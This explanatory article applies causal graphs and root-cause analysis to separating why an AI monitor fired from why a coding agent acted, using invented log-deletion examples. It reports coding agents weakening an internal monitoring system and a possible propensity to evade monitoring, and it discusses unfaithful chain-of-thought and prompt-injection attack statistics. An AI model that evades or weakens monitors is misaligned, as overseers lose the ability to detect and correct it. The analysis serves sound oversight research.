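# Causal graphs as evidence for why a monitor raised an alert or an AI system acted as it did

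## What is being explained when someone asks what caused an alert?

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no loops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the method to the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. Epidemiologists, econometricians, computer scientists and philosophers have added to it since. More recently, investigators of AI systems have used causal graphs to study why an AI agent did something alarming. A graph lets them write down possible explanations in a form they can test against logs, repeated runs, edited inputs and measurements inside the model.

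Such an investigation often starts from a monitor, a program (often itself a language model) that reads an AI system's actions, reasoning or internals and raises an alert on any stretch of work it classifies as suspicious. IT Brief UK describes a monitor at OpenAI that covered tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (records of single runs) in five months. It raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations. Many of those alerts came from deliberate red-teaming, so part of their cause was an employee trying to provoke bad behaviour.

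### Two questions in one

Someone who asks what caused an alert may want to know why the monitor fired or why the agent acted as it did. The monitor fired because of a phrase in the transcript, its threshold, the wording of its prompt, or chance. The agent acted because of its instructions, the files it read, its training, and chance. If an engineer lowers the threshold, the monitor raises more alerts but the agent's behavior doesn't change.

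People merge the two questions because they usually first learn of the behaviour from the alert. But a company can know in detail what its agents did and still not know why. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened an internal monitoring system. Reuters, in *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, quoted the company as saying that it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), OpenAI is considering two explanations. The models may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may have "a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring in particular". Either would account for what the agents did. To distinguish between them, the company plans paired evaluations, resampling (rerunning the model many times from a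 chosen point in a transcript) and probes of the models' internal activations. These are all experiments on the agent, and studying why a monitor did or did not fire would not show which explanation is correct.

### A deleted log file

The following small example is invented. A coding agent, which is a language model with access to a repository and a command line, works on a programming task. It reads some files, writes out its reasoning, and deletes a log file. A monitor reads the reasoning and the commands and raises an alert. Five variables describe a run, each 1 for yes or 0 for no.

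| Symbol | Variable | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| D | The task is difficult | None in the graph |
| N | A file that the agent reads contains a note, say "old logs can go" | D |
| R | The agent's written reasoning proposes deleting the log | N |
| A | The agent deletes the log | D, R |
| M | The monitor raises an alert | R, A |

The arrows are therefore D→N, D→A, N→R, R→A, R→M and A→M. Difficulty affects the note because hard tasks tend to come from old, untidy repositories where people leave such notes. It affects the deletion because a stuck agent tries more commands. R is a yes-or-no property of the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts.

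Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, points out that a graph's assumptions lie in the arrows it lacks. This graph has no arrow directly from N to A, so it assumes that the note can influence the deletion only through what the agent writes. This strong assumption may well be false. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, cite experiments in which biased prompts and hints changed models' answers although the written reasoning did not acknowledge them. Anyone persuaded by those results should add an arrow from N to A. The lack of an arrow from D to R is also doubtful, since a hard task probably changes the reasoning whether or not there is a note.

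"Direct" means direct only relative to the variables in the graph. If an analyst adds a permission check between R and A, two arrows replace the original one. A real agent also works in a loop, reasoning, acting, reading the result and reasoning again. To keep the graph free of loops, the analyst gives each step its own variables, so that the first action affects the second piece of reasoning but not the reverse.

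Because of the arrow R→M, explaining the alert is different from explaining the action. Suppose the agent writes that it will remove the log, then finds that the tests need it and leaves it alone. Then R = 1 and A = 0, and the monitor may well fire on the reasoning. The alert would have a cause even though there was no deletion to explain.

Some invented numbers illustrate how common this could be. Suppose an agent does one task many times with the same files, so that D and N do not vary. The agent's reasoning includes a proposal to delete the log in 40% of runs. The agent deletes the log in 60% of those runs and in 10% of the others. The monitor fires in 90% of runs with both the proposal and the deletion, in 50% with the proposal alone, in 40% with the deletion alone, and never otherwise. It therefore fires in 32% of all runs. Runs with a proposal but no deletion make up 16% of the total,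 and the monitor fires in half of them, or 8% of all runs. So a quarter of the alerts occur in runs with no deletion, even though the monitor works more or less as its builders intended.

Fu and colleagues use a similar model for their experiments on monitors. The agent's trajectory depends on the experimental condition and on randomness in the agent and its environment. A verifier, with its own randomness, turns the trajectory into an outcome label. A separate rule selects what the monitor sees, and the monitor's decision depends on that and on its own randomness. There is no arrow from the outcome label to the monitor's decision; both derive from the trajectory. When the monitor sees only the chain of thought, the rule withholds the final response. A similar restriction in the log-file example would remove the arrow A→M, so the monitor could detect a deletion only from what the agent had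 written about it.

### Equations and interventions

A structural causal model is a causal graph with an equation for each variable, giving its value from its direct causes and a noise term. For the log file:

```
D = f_D(U_D)
N = f_N(D, U_N)
R = f_R(N, U_R)
A = f_A(D, R, U_A)
M = f_M(R, A, U_M)
```

The functions can be arbitrarily complicated, and f_R here contains a whole language model. The noise terms, the Us, stand for everything that affects a variable but isn't in the graph. For R, that includes the random draws the model uses to pick its words. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) assumes in its definition that the noise terms are mutually independent, while Fu and colleagues do not. The assumption matters in practice because it rules out hidden common causes. Suppose the logs mix two versions of the agent, and one version both writes more about tidying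 up and deletes more files. Then U_R and U_A are correlated, because the graph leaves out the agent's version.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside, which cuts its link to its usual causes. In the equations, the line for X becomes X = x and the other lines stay the same. In the graph, the arrows into X disappear. An engineer who inserts the note into the file regardless of the task is performing do(N = 1), and one who makes the log undeletable is performing do(A = 0). An intervention can affect only variables downstream of X. Blocking the deletion therefore leaves D, N and R unchanged, and the alert can still go off through R→M.

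The definition requires an intervention to leave the other mechanisms unchanged, but real edits do not always do so. If someone replaces the agent's reasoning with her own text and the agent reacts to the text's odd style, she has done more than set R.

Setting a variable is also different from selecting the cases where it happened to take that value. Among runs in which the agent chooses to delete the log, the monitor above fires 80% of the time, written P(M = 1 | A = 1). If an engineer instead forces the deletion in every run, the same monitor fires 60% of the time, written P(M = 1 | do(A = 1)). The rates differ because the monitor responds to what the agent writes as well as to the deletion. When the agent chooses to delete the log, it has written about doing so in 80% of cases. Forcing the deletion doesn't change the reasoning that comes before it, so innocent reasoning precedes forced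 deletions as often as it occurs across all runs. Only the 60% figure describes how deletion affects the alert rate.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. D is a confounder of N and A. A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another, as the note affects the deletion through R. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and selecting cases by its value creates an association between its causes.

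Colliders are the least intuitive of these. A is a collider because it has arrows coming in from both D and R. In this graph, difficulty and reasoning are independent among runs that all have the note. Among only those that ended in a deletion, however, the two are related. If the task was easy, difficulty did not push the agent towards deleting, so it is more likely that the reasoning did. This relationship comes purely from how the runs were selected. M is also a collider, of R and A, so studying only the runs that a monitor flagged can distort the relationship between those two.

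*Methods in causal inference. Part 4* sets out the rules for causal graphs used in epidemiology and psychology. Holding fixed a common cause, or a variable in the middle of a chain, blocks the association that runs through it. Holding fixed a common effect creates an association that was not there before. An analyst should therefore not control for every column in the log. If she wants the effect of the note on deletion and controls for R, she blocks the only path by which the note could work and will find no effect, even if there is one. If she controls for M, she may find an effect that isn't real.

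A mediator also makes it possible to split an effect into direct and indirect parts. The total effect of the reasoning on the alert is the change in the alert rate when R is set to 1 instead of 0 and everything downstream responds. With the numbers above, the monitor fires in 74% of runs under do(R = 1) and 4% under do(R = 0), a total effect of 70 percentage points. The direct effect is the change when R is set to 1 instead of 0 but A is held fixed. It is 50 points whether A is held at 0 (50% versus 0%) or at 1 (90% versus 40%). Most of the effect of suspicious reasoning on this monitor is therefore direct, and the remaining 20 points pass through the deletion.

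The split is clean because the invented monitor adds its two clues together. If a monitor fired only when it detected both a proposal and a deletion, R would have no direct effect with A held at 0 and a large one with A held at 1. The direct effect would then depend on the value of A, so anyone reporting it would have to state that value.

### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them.

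| Level | Pearl's short form | For the log file | Evidence at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | What is? | Do runs with the note end in deletion more often? | Logs |
| Intervention | What if I do X? | If we put the note into the file, how often will the agent delete the log? | Runs in which someone sets N |
| Counterfactual | Was it X that caused Y? | The note was there and the agent deleted the log. Would it have done so without the note? | The equations, or something equivalent to them |

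The association is P(A = 1 | N = 1), and the intervention is P(A = 1 | do(N = 1)). For the counterfactual, let A(0) be what the agent would have done in this same run had the note been absent. The counterfactual probability is then P(A(0) = 0 | N = 1, A = 1), the chance that the log would have survived without the note, given that the note was in fact present and the log did not survive.

Pearl claims that information from a lower level of the hierarchy cannot by itself answer a question at a higher one. A shop cannot tell from sales figures alone what would happen if it doubled its prices, because customers may react to the change. Controlled experiments cannot show how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it, because nobody can return the patient to the time before treatment. This is easier in software, where an engineer can restore an agent to an earlier state, though she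 would also have to restore the noise terms to get a true counterfactual. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* describes interventional questions as typically looking ahead to what an action would bring about, and counterfactual questions as looking back at events that have already occurred.

Questions about an incident are nearly always backward-looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) distinguishes claims about particular events, such as "The drought caused the famine", from claims about kinds of events, such as "Drowsy driving causes crashes". "This note led to this deletion" is a claim of the first type, and it names an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. "Notes like this tend to lead to deletions" is a claim of the second type. Either claim can be true without the other. Notes might double the rate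 of deletion even though this agent, on this hard task, would have deleted the log regardless. It might also be that notes hardly ever lead to deletions but this one did.

The graph alone also doesn't show the actual cause of an alert. An arrow means that one variable can affect another under some settings of the remaining variables. The arrow A→M is therefore present in every run, including the one where the agent decided against the action and the monitor fired on the reasoning alone. Identifying which arrows mattered in a particular run requires the variables' values from that run.

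### A note that does nothing

Suppose now that the note has no effect at all. The agent's reasoning does not respond to it, and the arrow N→R might as well not be there. Hard and easy tasks are equally common. The note is present in 80% of hard tasks and 20% of easy ones, and the agent deletes the log in 50% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones. In 1,000 runs that gives:

| Runs | With the note | Deletions | Without the note | Deletions |
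|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (500) | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Easy (500) | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 210 (42%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The agent deletes logs in 42% of runs with the note and 18% of runs without it, but the note does not cause the difference. The runs with the note are mostly hard tasks, and the agent deletes more logs on hard tasks. Someone who compares only the totals could still conclude that the note caused the deletions, especially if she opens a transcript, reads in a file that old logs can be deleted, and then sees the agent delete one a few steps later.

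Under the intervention do(N = 1), an engineer puts the note into every file, so its presence no longer depends on difficulty, and half the runs with the note are now easy ones. The deletion rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. The rate is the same under do(N = 0), so responding to the incident by removing such notes from every repository would not change the deletion rate.

Whether the investigator could have found this out from the logs depends on what they contain. If they record only the note and the deletion, her 42% and 18% fit a world in which the note does nothing and an unrecorded difficulty drives both variables. They fit equally well a world with no confounder, in which the note raises the deletion rate from 18% to 42%. Both worlds produce the same table of frequencies, but the note's effect is zero in the first and 24 points in the second. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues,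 2026), which applies the three levels to the internals of language models, makes the general point that a correlation between two things is consistent with one causing the other, and equally with a confounder causing both.

The missing property is called identifiability. A causal quantity is identifiable if the available evidence and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. *Do-calculus enables estimation of causal effects in partially observed biomolecular pathways*, a cell biology paper, defines this for graphs by requiring that all models that fit the graph and produce the same observed distribution also give the same answer. The effect of the note is not identifiable when the graph allows a hidden common cause and the logs hold only N and A. More runs would not help, because they would only estimate the same two percentages more precisely.

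The experiment can identify the note's average effect, but not its effect in a single run. A deletion rate of 30% both with and without the note could mean that the note never matters, or that it causes a deletion in some runs and prevents one in equally many others. The note could even have caused every deletion that occurred when it was present. The example rules this out only by stipulating that the note does nothing, which a real investigator cannot do.

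If the logs do record difficulty, she can get the average effect without an experiment by comparing runs of equal difficulty. Among hard tasks, 50% end in deletion whether or not the note is present, and among easy tasks, 10% do. She then weights the two groups by their share of all runs, which again gives 30% with the note and 30% without. Pearl writes this calculation as a sum over the values of the confounder, here Σ P(A | N, D = d) P(D = d). The sum is an estimand, the exact quantity a study is meant to measure, while an estimate is the value a particular set of logs yields. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* states when such an adjustment is legitimate. The variables adjusted for must not be effects of the supposed cause, and they must block every "back-door" path, meaning every path between cause and outcome that begins with an arrow into the cause. Here the only such path is N←D→A,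 and D blocks it.

All of this assumes that difficulty is the only common cause. Pearl notes that the data can neither refute nor corroborate that assumption when the logs contain only D, N and A and the graph allows an arrow between every pair. If the age of the repository also drives both the notes and the deletions, the adjusted figure is wrong, and the error can't be detected from those three columns. Logging the reasoning too makes the graph testable, because it implies, for instance, that difficulty and reasoning are unrelated among runs with the same value of N. I suspect a real agent's logs would contradict that quite quickly.

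## What can logs alone show about the cause of an alert?

Whoever drew the graph of the deleted log file already had a view of how the agent works. An investigator without such a view may hope to learn the causal graph from the observations in the logs, without intervening. Statisticians call this causal discovery. Different graphs imply different patterns of independence between variables, so an analyst can check which patterns the logs contain and discard the graphs that don't fit.

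### The PC algorithm on three variables

*Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) describes one of the oldest causal discovery methods, the PC algorithm, which uses conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third if, among cases with the same value of the third, knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

Take 1,000 invented runs on tasks of equal difficulty. The log records the note (N), the proposal to delete (R) and the deletion (A).

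| Deletions | With the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning proposes deletion | 150 of 300 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| No proposal | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All runs | 170 of 500 (34%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

PC goes through these steps:

1. Join every pair of variables with a plain line: N–R, R–A and N–A.
2. Remove the line between any pair that is independent outright. No pair is. Proposals and deletions are both more common with the note, and deletions are more common after a proposal.
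3. Test each pair again given the remaining variable. Among runs with the same value of R, the deletion rate is the same with and without the note, so N and A are independent given R. Remove N–A. The other two lines stay.
4. Look for colliders. N and A both connect to R but not to each other. If they had been independent without holding R fixed, R would be a collider and PC would draw arrows into it from both sides. They became independent only with R fixed, so R is not a collider.
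5. Use the arrows found so far to work out the direction of other lines. Here there are none to use.

The result is N–R–A, without any arrows. (In a real log the rates would never match exactly, so the software runs a statistical test at each step.)

Three graphs fit this result: N→R→A, N←R←A and N←R→A. In all three, holding R fixed blocks the association between the note and the deletion. They are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same independences, so we can't distinguish them by observed independences, however many runs we have. The choice matters because reversing an arrow can change which variable we blame for an alert.

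Some methods distinguish between equivalent graphs by assuming more about the equations, for example that effects are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve. Glymour and colleagues note that it is generally hard to recover the direction of causation this way when the variables are discrete. Much of what an analyst extracts from an agent's log is discrete, because it consists of yes-or-no values.

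### What time order settles

An investigator usually also knows the order of events. The note was in the file before the run began, and the agent wrote its reasoning before it ran the command. Later events cannot cause earlier ones, so only N→R→A remains.

Time order can help fix the direction of arrows within a time period as well as between periods. *Do we become wiser with time?* (Bang and Didelez, 2023) sorts variables into periods and forbids arrows from later periods to earlier ones. In its example of a graph with seven lines, independences alone fix the direction of two. Sorting the variables into three periods raises that to six. Two of the new arrows join variables in the same period, and their direction is fixed because the opposite one would create a collider that the data rule out.

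But time order can only rule arrows out. Bang and Didelez point out that an earlier variable may be a cause of a later one, or there may be no arrow between them. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) extends the method to graphs with hidden variables, where the periods still forbid some arrows but don't require any. Similarly, an agent may read hundreds of lines before it deletes a file, and the order of events in the transcript doesn't show which of those lines, if any, led to the deletion.

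### When causes may be hidden

PC assumes that the log contains every common cause of the variables in it. FCI (Fast Causal Inference) does not make this assumption. It removes lines much as PC does but marks each end of a line separately. An arrowhead at a variable means this variable does not cause the one at the other end. A circle means the data are not enough to determine whether the variable causes the other. If a line has arrowheads at both ends, neither variable causes the other and they share a hidden common cause.

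Glymour and colleagues show how this works with four recorded variables and one hidden one. For an agent, the hidden variable could again be its version, which affects both how much it writes about tidying up and how many files it deletes. Suppose the writing has no effect on the deletions. In some runs, the prompt asks for longer explanations, which affects only the writing. In some runs, the disk is nearly full, which affects only the deletions.

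The prompt is then associated with the writing, and the writing with the deletions, but the prompt is independent of the deletions. That makes the writing a collider, so FCI puts arrowheads into it. The full disk is independent of the writing, so FCI also puts arrowheads into the deletions. The line between the writing and the deletions therefore has an arrowhead at each end, which means FCI has detected a hidden common cause even though nobody logged the version.

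FCI could not do this from the writing and the deletions alone. Given only two variables that are associated, it draws a line with a circle at each end, which means that either variable may affect the other, a hidden common cause may affect both, or there may be a combination of these.

In the three-variable example, though, FCI and time order together can establish the arrow from the reasoning (R) to the deletion. If the model's internal state had already made the deletion likely before it wrote anything, and had also shaped what it wrote, R would be a collider between the note and that state. The note and the deletion would then be associated among runs with the same R, but the table shows no such association. So if the other assumptions hold, the log is enough to establish that the reasoning affects the deletion, without an experiment. The link between the note and the reasoning could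 still come from a hidden common cause, such as an old repository that both contains the note and prompts proposals to tidy up.

The argument holds only if the deletion rates in each row of the table are exactly equal in the long run. If the note also influences the deletion in some way that the written reasoning omits, no pair is independent, FCI removes no lines, and R→A no longer follows.

### Assumptions that agent logs break

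Both algorithms need the causal Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything not downstream of it once its direct causes are fixed. The condition can fail when logs record a variable too coarsely. R is a yes-or-no summary of what may be pages of text. If the note leads the agent to write a firmer proposal, and firmer proposals end in deletion more often, then N and A stay associated among runs with R = 1. The data then suggest a direct arrow from the note to the deletion, although the note acts only through the reasoning.

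Faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. It fails when two effects cancel, for instance if a note prompts the agent to propose more deletions but also to check more carefully before acting. It also fails when one variable copies another. Suppose an agent always does what it proposes, so that R and A are equal in every run, and the monitor responds to both. Among runs with the same R, A never varies, so PC finds A and M independent given R and removes the line between them. It removes the line between R and M for the same reason. The resulting graph connects the alert to neither the proposal nor the deletion, although both cause it.

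PC's assumption of no hidden common causes almost certainly fails for agents. The model version, the system prompt, the age of the repository and the model's internal state each affect many logged variables, and few logs record all of them. Both algorithms also treat runs as independent draws. Runs by agents that share a memory or a repository are not independent, since one run can delete a file that the next would have read.

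Even when the assumptions are sound, it is hard to bound the errors in a graph inferred from finite data. Glymour and colleagues say that searches based on faithfulness generally give no confidence intervals for the graph they produce. According to the tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, one incorrect independence test result can affect the entire graph.

Causal discovery can still produce a useful shortlist of possible causes. Glymour and colleagues describe a search for genes that affect when the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* flowers, using 21,326 genes and only 47 samples. Researchers ran the PC algorithm on 100 random halves of the data and ranked the genes by their estimated minimum effects. Five of the top 25 were already known to affect flowering. Researchers could test nine of the other 20 in viable mutant plants, and only those tests showed which four of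 the nine affect it.

### Studying only the flagged runs

The remaining assumption is that nobody has selected the cases by something the variables cause. An archive of alerts breaks it by design.

Suppose two faults occur independently, each in 10% of runs. An expired access token sends the agent looking for other credentials, and a full disk sends it deleting files. Either always triggers the alert, and nothing else does. In 1,000 runs:

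| | Full disk | Disk fine |
|---|---|---|
| Expired token | 10 | 90 |
| Token valid | 90 | 810 |

The monitor flags 190 runs, all except the 810 with neither fault. The token has expired in 100 of those 190 (53%), but in only 10 of the 100 flagged runs with a full disk (10%). Fixing the disks would cut the alert rate from 19% to 10% and leave expired tokens at 10% of runs. But in the flagged transcripts alone, each fault seems to protect against the other, so someone who reads only those might avoid fixing one for fear of causing the other.

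PC produces the correct graph when it is given all 1,000 runs. The faults are independent across those runs, so it removes the line between them and draws an arrow from each fault to the alert. In the 190 flagged runs alone, the faults are strongly associated, so PC keeps the line between them.

Selection can also reverse the apparent direction of a real effect. The first log-file monitor flags 320 runs in 1,000. Of these, 296 contain a proposal to delete, and 216 of the 296 (73%) end in a deletion. The other 24 all end in a deletion, because without a proposal only a deletion can set off the monitor. Among alerts, proposing a deletion therefore appears to make a deletion less likely, although across all runs it raises the deletion rate from 10% to 60%.

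The roughly 1,000 conversations that OpenAI's monitor flagged among tens of millions of trajectories would be a sample of this kind. A company can easily correct for this by also keeping a random tenth of its unflagged runs and counting each of them ten times, which recovers the frequencies for all runs, apart from sampling error.

### Edges drawn from execution logs

Several recent tools build graphs from a single failed run, where there are no frequencies to test. They read the arrows off the log instead. Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, does this for systems in which several language-model agents pass work to one another. Each action is a node, and AgentTrace draws three types of edge:

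- from each action to the same agent's next action
- from sending a message to receiving it
- from an action that produces data to an action that uses it

AgentTrace starts at the step where the error appeared, searches backwards up to ten edges, and scores every step it reaches. Position in the run and distance from the error together have a weight of 0.70, and the shape of the graph around the step has a weight of 0.20. The remaining 0.10 covers words such as "error" or "maybe", switches between agents, and stated confidence.

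Wang tested AgentTrace on 550 synthetic failures in ten domains, each a run of 8 to 15 actions with one inserted bug. AgentTrace ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of them. A 2023 version of GPT-4 identified the cause in 68.5% by reading the trace, and in nearly half of its wrong answers it chose the step where the error appeared.

But the position features alone reach 87.3%, while the graph-shape features alone reach only 34.5%. Wang had placed 60% of the bugs at the second or third step, so a scoring rule that has learned where bugs usually are will do well on this benchmark regardless of what the graph's edges mean. Wang argues that this is more than an artefact, since early planning decisions also shape everything after them in deployed systems. AgentTrace still finds 92.7% of bugs placed at the seventh step or later. However, the benchmark has no real incidents and no failures with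 two causes. The most common reason AgentTrace failed was that several steps were plausible root causes, which is probably normal in real investigations.

The edges in AgentTrace's graph show the order of actions and the movement of data. When building the benchmark, Wang tested causes by verifying that removing each bug prevented the error, but nobody has done this for the edges in a new log. Suppose an agent reads the note about old logs, writes its reasoning and deletes the file. AgentTrace would draw a path from the reading to the deletion even if the note had no effect. Someone would have to rerun the agent without the note to find out whether it did. The graph also can't show a common cause that the log omits, such as the difficulty of the task.

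A missing path is more informative. If the log records every channel through which one step could reach another, and no path connects them, the earlier step did not affect the later one. The graph can therefore narrow the search for a cause by ruling out steps.

The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) classifies AgentTrace as a method based on causal inference, but *DCFA* (2026) calls its dependency graph "causal-inspired" and does not claim to perform formal causal inference. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) lists hallucinated edges as a limitation because errors in the graph can make the diagnosis wrong.

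### Labels assigned by reading transcripts

A more common way to explain failures is to have a person or a language model read finished transcripts and assign each one a category. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) discusses two prominent examples. MAST derives 14 failure modes from 150 transcripts. HORIZON has a language model sort failures from more than 3,100 trajectories into seven categories, one of which is "History Error Accumulation". Both projects also ran experiments on whole systems or tasks, such as changing a system's design or lengthening its tasks, but neither tested whether the labelled problem caused the failure in a given transcript.

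Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that such a label cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that only accompanies it. MAST itself reports that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". If agents skip verification about as often when they succeed as when they fail, then counting how often they skip it in failed runs does little to explain the failures. Such labels are still useful for describing what went wrong and how often.

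Pakhomov and Nijkamp also show how a share of failures can mislead, using ActBench, a collection of paired harmless and adversarial agent runs. In the adversarial runs, an attacker plants content meant to make the agent do something unsafe. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could label the route by which this content reached the agent for 266 of the 300 pairs of tasks. Of 9,199 successful attacks on these tasks, 84.9% came through responses from outside services, and the rest through local files, memory or tool descriptions.

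The 84.9% mostly reflects the benchmark's mix of tasks, so it is not strong evidence that service responses are the more dangerous route. Of the 266 labelled task pairs, 225 (84.6%) deliver the attack through a service response. Attacks succeeded at similar rates, 58% through service responses (7,810 of 13,500) and 56% through the local routes (1,389 of 2,460).

Pakhomov and Nijkamp then adjusted for the type of unsafe behaviour and the method of attack. The adjusted odds ratio, which compares the odds of success by the two routes and equals 1 if they are the same, was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data are therefore compatible with service responses being either considerably safer than the other route or about twice as dangerous. The adjustment could do little because only one attack method appeared with both routes, with 195 task pairs for one route and 12 for the other.

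Counting only runs in which the agent demonstrably saw the planted content did not help either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could locate that moment in 97% of service runs but only 69% of local ones, just under the 70% they had required before calculating any results. They declared the measurement non-evaluable, so it is not evidence that one route is more dangerous or that the two are equally dangerous.

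### Testing a proposed graph

Even when logs cannot yield a graph, they can sometimes provide evidence against a proposed one. Every missing arrow implies an independence, and an analyst can count how many of these fail in the data. But the raw count is hard to judge, because it can be high even for a graph treated as correct. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, checked three such graphs, for proteins, cloud software and cars. The implied independences failed in 8%, 22% and 50% of tests respectively, where about 5% would be expected by chance.

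They therefore shuffle the names of the variables on the graph many times and count the failures for each shuffled version. If at most 5% of the shuffled graphs do as well as the proposed graph, they treat the proposed graph as better than random and call it "corroborated (but not verified)". Otherwise they count it as falsified. Small graphs may not be testable at all. For example, two of the six ways to place N, R and A on a chain put R in the middle, and those two are Markov equivalent. A third of the shuffles will therefore tie with N→R→A however much data there is, so that graph can never meet the 5% threshold.

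*Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) shows how to test a causal graph with only one unusual event, plus enough ordinary data to know what is unusual. The tests rely on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose an agent read an unusual number of files, at a level seen in one run in 10, and deleted a number seen in one run in 10,000. If the graph makes the reading the only cause of the deletions, and the deletion step worked normally, a jump this large has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Either the graph is wrong or the deletion step malfunctioned. The tests can allow for malfunctions if the analyst can put an upper limit on how many steps malfunctioned. They also assume continuous measurements, so they don't work on yes-or-no columns.

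The two groups' results on cloud software are probably the closest evidence on graphs like AgentTrace's. A slow service delays the services that call it, so engineers often take the map of which service calls which, reverse its arrows, and use it as a causal graph. Eulig and colleagues found that such a map was better than random. Orchard and colleagues confirmed this on a different application, but under heavy traffic the map failed their tests for almost every anomaly. So a graph taken from the flow of requests can contain information about causes and still be wrong.

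Orchard and colleagues say the event used for the test must not have been selected for being anomalous, because selecting it that way would make a correct graph look wrong too often. An alert is usually selected for that reason. An engineer can instead inject a fault, so that she knows the root cause, and test the graph on that fault before applying it to the alert.

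## If the causal graph is known, how is a single alert traced to a cause?

Engineers who run cloud services and online shops have long faced a version of this problem. When a dashboard shows one measurement far outside its normal range and several others that are unusual at the same moment, they try to find where the trouble began, which they call root cause analysis. An analyst starts with a causal graph she already trusts and looks for the variable that departed from its normal behaviour.

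### Scoring a surprise

Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, measure how unusual a value is with an outlier score. One version is:

```
S(x) = −log P(|X − mean| ≥ |x − mean|)
```

The probability is the share of ordinary cases that lie at least as far from the average as this one. With natural logarithms, a one-in-100 value scores 4.6 and a one-in-10,000 value scores 9.2. Two variables with the same score are equally unusual, whatever their units.

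The variable with the highest score may not be the cause of an alert, as Janzing and colleagues show with a small example. Suppose Y equals X plus noise, and both X and the noise have a standard deviation of 1. If X is 2 and the noise is 1, then Y is 3. That is 2.1 standard deviations from Y's average, which makes Y a slightly stronger outlier than X. But Y is high mostly because X is high, and nothing odd happened at Y itself, since noise of 1 or more occurs 16% of the time.

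They therefore use a conditional outlier score, which measures how unusual the value of a variable Y is given the values of its direct causes, and ignores its effects. If Y is about what would be expected given its causes, the analyst looks for the trouble further upstream.

### A chain of three measurements

Here is an invented example. Every hour, a company records three figures for its coding agents, each as a deviation from the normal level. X is the number of extra permissions granted, Y is the number of files deleted, and Z is the number of failed commands. A monitor raises an alert when Z reaches 4. The company's engineers believe that extra permissions lead to more deletions, and that missing files make commands fail:

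```
X = N_X
Y = X + N_Y
Z = Y + N_Z
```

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. In one hour X = 0.2, Y = 5.2 and Z = 5.0, and the monitor raises an alert. Subtracting each variable's cause from it leaves noise values of 0.2, 5.0 and −0.2. Permissions (X) were normal, deletions (Y) were five standard deviations higher than expected given the permissions, and failed commands (Z) were about as expected given the deletions. The analyst therefore traces the alert to Y.

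She now knows where to look but not what happened. Something outside the graph increased the number of deletions, and it could be a note in a file, a new version of the agent, or anything else nobody recorded.

### Dividing the anomaly among the noise terms

Janzing and colleagues also divide the target's outlier score among the variables upstream of it. In the chain, Z is the sum of the three noise terms. If the analyst knows none of them, the probability of a Z at least as extreme as 5.0 is 0.4%, which gives a score of 5.5. Once she knows all three, she knows Z and the probability is 1. So she can reveal the noise terms one at a time and credit each with the resulting change in log probability.

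The credit depends on the order, however. If she learns N_Y first, the probability rises from 0.4% to 50%. If she learns it last, the probability rises from about one in 1.7 million to 1. Janzing and colleagues solve this with the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players, which averages over every possible order:

```
credit of N_j = average over all orders of
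    log P(Z this extreme | N_j and the terms revealed before it)
  − log P(Z this extreme | the terms revealed before it)
```

For this alert, N_Y gets 8.7, N_X gets −1.5 and N_Z gets −1.7, which add up to 5.5. N_X gets negative credit because learning its value made such an extreme Z less likely. Before the analyst learned N_X, it might have been large enough to explain the failed commands, but it was only 0.2.

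Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with every variable added. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms*, avoid this by moving the noise terms gradually from ordinary values to the observed ones and adding up each term's effect on the score. The computation grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. Their method can also attribute an alert to a faulty connection between variables, such as a bad router between two healthy servers, while the earlier method could attribute it only to a variable. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) develops the same gradual approach.

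### The same numbers on a reversed chain

All of this depends on the direction of the arrows. Suppose the engineers have the story backwards. Commands fail, the agents delete files in search of a fix, and they need extra permissions to do so. The graph is then Z→Y→X, which is Markov equivalent to the first. With suitable equations it produces exactly the same distribution of X, Y and Z:

```
Z = noise with variance 3
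Y = (2/3) Z + noise with variance 2/3
X = (1/2) Y + noise with variance 1/2
```

The table gives the surprise at each variable in standard deviations, given its cause in the graph.

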